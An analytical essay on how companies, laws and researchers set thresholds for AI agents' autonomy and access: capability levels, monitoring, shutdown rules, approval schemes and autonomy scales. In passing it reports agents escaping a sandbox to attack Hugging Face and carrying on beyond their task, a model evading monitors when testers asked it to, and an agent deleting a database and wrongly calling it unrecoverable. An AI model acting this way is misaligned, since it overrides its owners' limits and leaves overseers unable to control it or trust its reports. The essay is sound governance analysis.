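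| Google, research acceleration | Use of the model leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Makes a safety case before releasing the model or using it in high-risk ways internally, and strengthens security |
| Google, research automation | A model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Makes the same safety case, and recommends still stronger security for the whole industry |

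Anthropic uses "twice the usual rate" to mean two years of progress in one, which is quite demanding. If extra computing power and better methods together normally made AI training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

Only Anthropic's level for high-stakes settings mentions access, and it depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and what the system can reach. Anthropic expects the level to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in government. But Anthropic doesn't specify how much access is too much, and its own plan for that level is to publish reports. It recommends that the whole industry restrict and monitor such systems as the risk becomes harder to rule out, and expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

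Google and OpenAI treat limited access as one possible safeguard for a dangerous model. Google's list of safeguards includes "limiting affordances", which means restricting the actions available to a model, and OpenAI's includes "restricted permissions". Neither company sets a level of access that would by itself require a decision.

### What happened to "model autonomy"

OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories in its safety framework, published in December 2023. The other three were hacking, persuasion, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded each category from low to critical, and would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards. The autonomy category covered what a model was able to do without help, so leaving a weak model running overnight with a company's passwords would not have raised its score.

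In April 2025 OpenAI split the category into three parts. It kept tracking self-improvement, because faster AI research could produce new dangers before anyone noticed them. It moved the other two, long-range autonomy and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, to "research categories". OpenAI studies these but doesn't set thresholds that a model must stay below.

OpenAI's reason was that it didn't yet understand the two risks well enough. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is sensible for a policy about catastrophes, but Replit's deleted database and the leaks from Microsoft's Copilot fell far below it.

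Even critics of the new framework treated this change as minor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the new version, listed the research categories under "noncentral stuff".

Google also dropped the word "autonomy". The first framework from its AI lab, Google DeepMind (2024), treated autonomy as a separate domain. The closest equivalent in the 2026 version is the level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns whether a model could escape oversight. A model with access to everything its user owns wouldn't reach that level if it openly did whatever the user asked.

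### Did autonomy trigger the safeguards on ChatGPT agent?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated a release as having High capability in biology and chemistry for the first time. Because the rating concerned those two fields, it does not show that OpenAI considered the agent too autonomous for ordinary safeguards.

Autonomy did help bring ChatGPT agent under review. OpenAI's framework covers any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, and significant new features can also lead OpenAI to reassess an existing model. But the High level depends on whether a model can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with basic technical training, make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

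Autonomy may also have affected the assessment, because OpenAI's biology tests cover how well a model uses tools, for example to order ingredients online. An agent with a browser might do better on these tests than the same model without one.

Three weeks later, though, OpenAI gave the same classification to GPT-5's reasoning model, which most people used as a chatbot. By July 2026 it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). So the classification probably depended more on the models' knowledge and reasoning than on how independently they could act.

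The High level required better security and stronger safeguards against misuse. It didn't restrict which of a user's accounts the agent could open. OpenAI did limit the agent's memory and terminal, but those limits weren't tied to the biology threshold, and OpenAI could lift them without showing that the agent had become less capable in biology.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

Astra is a better example of a capability limit that led to tighter control of an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file.

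The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model like Astra until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising a revision. In the meantime, some Astra training continued under tighter security.

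OpenAI also began to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, and estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it applied similar monitoring to customers' use of tools and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore restricted agents' actions because of a finding about the model's capabilities.

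This has two weaknesses. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try, although it behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the law treats agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates many AI systems by their purpose, so an agent that screens job applicants is generally "high-risk", while one that reads someone's email and books their travel generally isn't, even if it has far more access. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it, and the oversight has to suit the system's level of autonomy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

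The Act has other rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can add other models to this group, and the factors it may consider include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access. These factors therefore help decide which developers must assess and reduce their models' risks, but the Act sets no maximum for autonomy or access to tools.

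California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Covered incidents include a model carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight". The law therefore includes lack of oversight in its definition of this harm, but it still allows a company to let an agent work unsupervised.

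SB 53 largely leaves each developer to choose its own thresholds, so the state can't enforce a limit on access if the company hasn't set one. The companies also keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their main policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the requirements of California and the EU and uses the computing thresholds in those laws, which its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't depend on.

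Congress had passed nothing comparable by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
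- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These frameworks and laws mostly limit capability. Requiring approval before release would set a real threshold, because someone outside the company could refuse. But if the requirement applied only to new models, a developer could get a model approved as a chatbot and later connect it to customers' bank accounts without further approval, unless the regulator treated that as a new release.

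The SAFE AI Act would also affect access indirectly, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company that has to pay for the harm its agents cause has a good reason to limit what they can access. But liability wouldn't specify how much access is too much, and much of the harm would happen before the company paid for it.

### Microsoft's rule about shutdown

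Microsoft introduced a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than get around the rules.

This is a limit on behaviour, and it would apply regardless of how capable a model is or how many tools an agent has. It also addresses what went wrong at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents recognised that they were outside their task and carried on.

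There is some evidence that training can produce this kind of restraint. OpenAI built tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests after learning about that failure, so the results are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

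Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. A promise to accept shutdown also helps only if someone is watching the model and knows when to stop it. An agent that would accept shutdown could still leak a file while its owner is asleep.

### The case for limiting capability

Capability limits have a practical advantage because the company that trains a model can test it before release, even though it can't foresee everything that customers will connect to it. Safeguards built into the model are also present wherever customers use it.

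A company also can't easily avoid a capability limit by renaming its product. A model that can help a novice make a weapon can do so whether the company sells it as an assistant, an agent or a "coworker". A rule about agents would lead to arguments over what counts as an agent, and a rule about browser tools would not have covered Claude Fable 5 opening a browser with ordinary code.

Models' capabilities are getting harder to measure, though, especially their ability to do AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it replaced its whole safety policy with one that relies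 more on published reports and less on fixed commitments.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research group GovAI, welcomed the greater transparency and said it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that the company wouldn't keep. But GovAI also pointed out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

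Outside testers could make the measurements more credible, but they don't cover every category. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and hacking, but nobody outside OpenAI had evaluated self-improvement. The post argued that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses a threshold, because the companies have so much money at stake. That seems right, particularly for a threshold that is supposed to halt development. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of Google's framework, judged it an improvement but found that it still had "limited external accountability".

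### Credentials, memory and unattended work

Better measurement wouldn't fix the main gap, which is that a model's score stays the same when a user gives the agent a password, turns on memory or stops reading permission prompts. These changes most increased agents' autonomy and access in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities. Each dot has its own computer and works across whatever apps its user connects. The user sets goals and rules for what the dot may do on its own, and OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts.

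OpenAI released dots on 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra, the model that powers them. In an appendix added to Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) described dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". That is reasonable for a capability framework, since the model hadn't changed. But someone who gives a dot their email and calendar and leaves it working overnight grants it much more access and autonomy than someone who asks Astra a question.

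The framework could have covered that step. It applies when a company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model and the change makes the earlier safety reports out of date. However, those reports concern catastrophic abilities, and a dot that forwards the wrong documents unnoticed for a month would be far below that level. In August, OpenAI had promised to make the framework better reflect "the environments in which" its future models operate. A level based on the environment could have depended on how many accounts a dot may hold and how long it may work before a person checks.

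## Which points on the path could serve as thresholds?

To limit how many accounts a dot may hold, OpenAI would have had to choose a number and define what counts as an account. It would have found few examples to copy, because existing thresholds are "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

A usable threshold has to meet four requirements. Its definition must be precise enough for people to agree on whether a product has crossed it. Someone outside the company must be able to see when a product crosses it. The company must be able to recognise the threshold before reaching it, so that people can decide in advance whether to cross it. And a regulator or court must be able to hold someone, such as a developer or an employer, to it.

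A threshold only requires someone to decide whether to go ahead. People who propose "red lines", meaning things AI must never do, set stricter criteria. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others write that a red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. Most steps towards autonomy, such as letting an AI send emails, aren't obviously unacceptable, so they would make poor red lines but could still be thresholds.

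Limits on access are also easier to check than limits on behaviour. It is much easier to prove that an agent has no payment tool than to prove that it would never use one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, argues that developers should have to prove their systems won't cross a red line, but concedes that they probably can't do so with today's language models.

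### Seven candidates

| Candidate | What crossing it means | Approximate date in a widely used product |
|---|---|---|
| Changing things | The agent can alter something outside the conversation as well as read it | March 2023, ChatGPT with Zapier's plugin |
| Running code with network access | Code that the model writes can exchange data with the internet | February 2025, Claude Code |
| Holding a user's credentials | The agent can act in an account that belongs to the user | March 2023, ChatGPT with Zapier's plugin |
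| Irreversible actions | The agent can do something that nobody can fully undo | March 2023 for email through Zapier, January 2025 for purchases through Operator |
| Acting without approval of each action | The agent makes changes that no person has individually approved | January 2025, Operator |
| Working with no person present | The agent carries out a task while nobody is watching | May 2025, OpenAI's Codex |
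| Writing to systems that train or test AI | The agent can edit the code, data or settings that developers use to build or evaluate models | February 2025, Claude Code |

Enthusiasts crossed several of these thresholds earlier with Auto-GPT, which could run code and skip approvals in the spring of 2023. Zapier's plugin crossed three at once, although OpenAI first offered it only to a small group.

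Companies already use the line between reading and changing things as a threshold. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The line can blur, however. In one of the framework's examples, a command copies an entire database into a compressed backup file, and CodeBuddy tells the user that this is "a read-only operation" because the original database stays the same. But the backup is a second copy of the data, which someone could steal. GET requests similarly blurred the line when they leaked data while supposedly only fetching pages.

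*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency NIST based on a workshop of about 140 experts, divides access into read-only, constrained writing and unrestricted writing, and distinguishes trusted environments from untrusted ones. A coding agent in a trusted project and a computer-use agent on the open internet can both write freely, but strangers can much more easily plant instructions for the computer-use agent to read.

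Network access can be partial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had access only to an internal service for installing software packages, and they still got out. A rule that counted such a service as network access would also apply to ChatGPT's code interpreter.

An agent can use an account without seeing the password, as Operator did, so "holding credentials" has to mean being able to act in an account, however the agent got in. Defined that way, it is one of the most usable candidates for a threshold. Somebody has to sign in or grant access, which provides a moment to decide, and the bank or employer that runs the account can withdraw access without the AI company's help. But a bank may not be able to tell an agent from its customer if both use the same browser.

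Irreversibility is closer to what people fear, but harder to define. IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. A sale is harder to classify. An agent can cancel an order in a shop's software within seconds, but by then the shop may already owe the customer the goods. Whether a deletion is permanent can also depend on backups the agent doesn't know about. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his database was gone, but he was able to restore it.

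Requiring approval for each of an agent's actions leaves open who may give it. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes how Codex's Auto-review has a separate reviewer agent give the final approval. A company using it could truthfully report that every risky action had been reviewed, even if no person had seen any of them.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) questions whether individual approval is the right line at all, since institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action. It proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions an agent may take by itself. In simplified form, an action a is in the envelope if:

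P(a is within the rules) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose α is 90% for a calendar entry and 99.9% for a payment. An agent that is 95% sure the user has authorised each one should add the entry and ask about the payment. This works only if the agent judges consent accurately, and misjudging consent was the main weakness of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

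A regulator would find it hard to tell whether a person is present, and a person who is present may not be supervising closely. Someone can sit at a desk all day while dozens of agents work in parallel and report only their failures, an arrangement Osmani calls "management by exception". OpenAI's watch mode could check whether one user was active on one page, but a regulator couldn't do that for millions of people. A regulator could more realistically require developers to get permission before they offer an unattended mode.

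Almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. One would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", as DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) reported. A programmer who asks Claude Code to fix a training script arguably provides both approval and assistance, so ordinary use doesn't break that rule.

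Indirect improvement is harder to classify. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, most of them AI researchers. One interviewee brought up compiler optimisation. A compiler turns a program into instructions a computer can run. An agent that improved one could speed up the training of every later model without touching any system that people think of as AI. Most of this work would also happen inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see it. A researcher at a leading lab expected that getting people to verify that they were following such rules would be "a nightmare".

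Another participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. The remark was about self-improving AI, but most of the candidate thresholds involve the same trade-off. A rule about credentials is concrete, but it treats the password to a streaming service the same as the password to a payroll system. A rule about irreversible actions would match the harm more closely, but people would constantly argue about it.

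Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed lines. Reporting would also help regulators enforce fixed lines, because they can't act on a crossing they don't know about.

### Could outsiders have seen agents start to act?

Stein's study of public MCP tools is a good test of how visible the move from reading to acting was. Stein collected MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used a language model to sort their tools into NIST's categories. A tool counted as an action tool if it directly changed something, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's classifications 81% of the time.

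Action tools were 36% of the tools that developers published, but their share of downloads more than doubled in 16 months, to 65%. Among tools from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files. Payments were an exception, and the number of servers that could make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

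Outsiders could have seen much of this at the time, because developers described their tools in public and monthly download figures were available for many of them. But Stein gathered the figures on 1 March 2026, after the period had ended, so the study is better evidence that monitoring was possible than that anyone was doing it. The study was, however, part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, who wanted early signs of agents making payments.

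Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, and couldn't see companies' private tools. The study also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. If a server began by reading data and later added an action tool, the study counts that tool as if it had been there from the start. This would make the early share of action tools look too high, so the real increase may have been steeper.

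This kind of monitoring is also becoming less informative. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and their use is harder to infer than that of a tool for sending cryptocurrency. An agent with a browser tool could be reading the news or emptying an account. Stein warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

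### Five levels of autonomy

Some researchers have proposed scales instead of a single threshold. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer, and the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

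| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes. |
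| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a login or a sign-off. It chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and finds its own way around obstacles. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues call these sketches "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The scale can't determine which level to stop at because it doesn't measure what is at stake. Level 3 could be reckless for a hospital's prescriptions, even if level 5 might be fine for a report nobody relies on.

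A lower level of autonomy isn't always safer. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that could earn money by itself except for one simple approval would be about as risky as one that needed no approval. They also think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, or for material so complex that people would only add mistakes.

Different scales can rank the same product differently. Osmani describes six levels but argues that a single ladder conflates how far one agent goes alone with how well a person coordinates many agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the top it writes and runs new code. ChatGPT's code interpreter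 was writing and running code in March 2023, with users present to read the results. It could be at the top of this scale and near the bottom of the scale based on users' roles.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and argue that nobody should develop one. They examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change as an agent gains autonomy. They expected both benefits and risks to grow for efficiency, but mainly found more risk for privacy, safety and security.

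Mitchell and colleagues set the threshold at agents that write their own code, because developers can foresee less of what those agents might do. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a security breach that nobody planned for. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

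Supporters of full autonomy hope that very advanced AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most advanced systems. They see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

Their argument about foresight is stronger than their argument that risk grows with autonomy. If risk rises steadily, that is a reason for caution at every level, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be at the highest level.

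The definition also makes the line hard to recognise in advance, so a company could build a forbidden system without knowing it. Every coding agent writes and runs code, and a sandbox stops being a predefined constraint once the agent gets out of it. OpenAI thought it had confined the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

The missile example strongly supports independent human checks where a mistake could start a war. It is less relevant to an agent editing a web page, where automated tests can catch an error and a programmer can reverse it. The people who checked the missile warning also had other evidence to compare it with, which a programmer looking at a permission prompt often lacks.

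Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents, but they acknowledge that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the degree of autonomy, the task and how people are involved. One could therefore argue that no single threshold is right for every case.

### Does the right line depend on the task?

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that deciding when an agent should advise and when it should act requires "commitments rather than a generic autonomy policy", with different commitments for each field. In Osmani's example, rewriting a payment system can justify more autonomy than writing documentation if the payment system has strong tests and changes are easy to undo, but nobody can say for certain what the documentation should contain.

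IMDA's guidance describes how Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, decided which of its own IT requests an AI agent could handle alone. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to fix them. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

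This is a convincing argument against giving every agent the same amount of autonomy, but a weaker one against drawing lines, because Dayos drew two. The result also depends heavily on who does the scoring. Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't make someone forget what they have read. It also lists "permission modifications", which sound rather similar to requests for access, among the changes the agent can't make.

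A general rule could require someone to set a threshold before an agent starts work, but let each industry decide where to set it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would work roughly this way. A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it operates at or below a certain level of autonomy, and an outside body would test the agent. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could edit a database, it would have to renew the certificate, even if the model hadn't changed.

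In the proposed test, evaluators would first run the agent without human help, then add help until it succeeded, and set its level by how much it needed. The flaw is that an agent too clumsy to pass alone could get a lower level even if its developer had set it up to run unsupervised, and a clumsy agent with no supervision may be the most dangerous combination.

Renewals could also become a burden for companies that add connections every week. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. But someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to classify access to its customers' records as minor.
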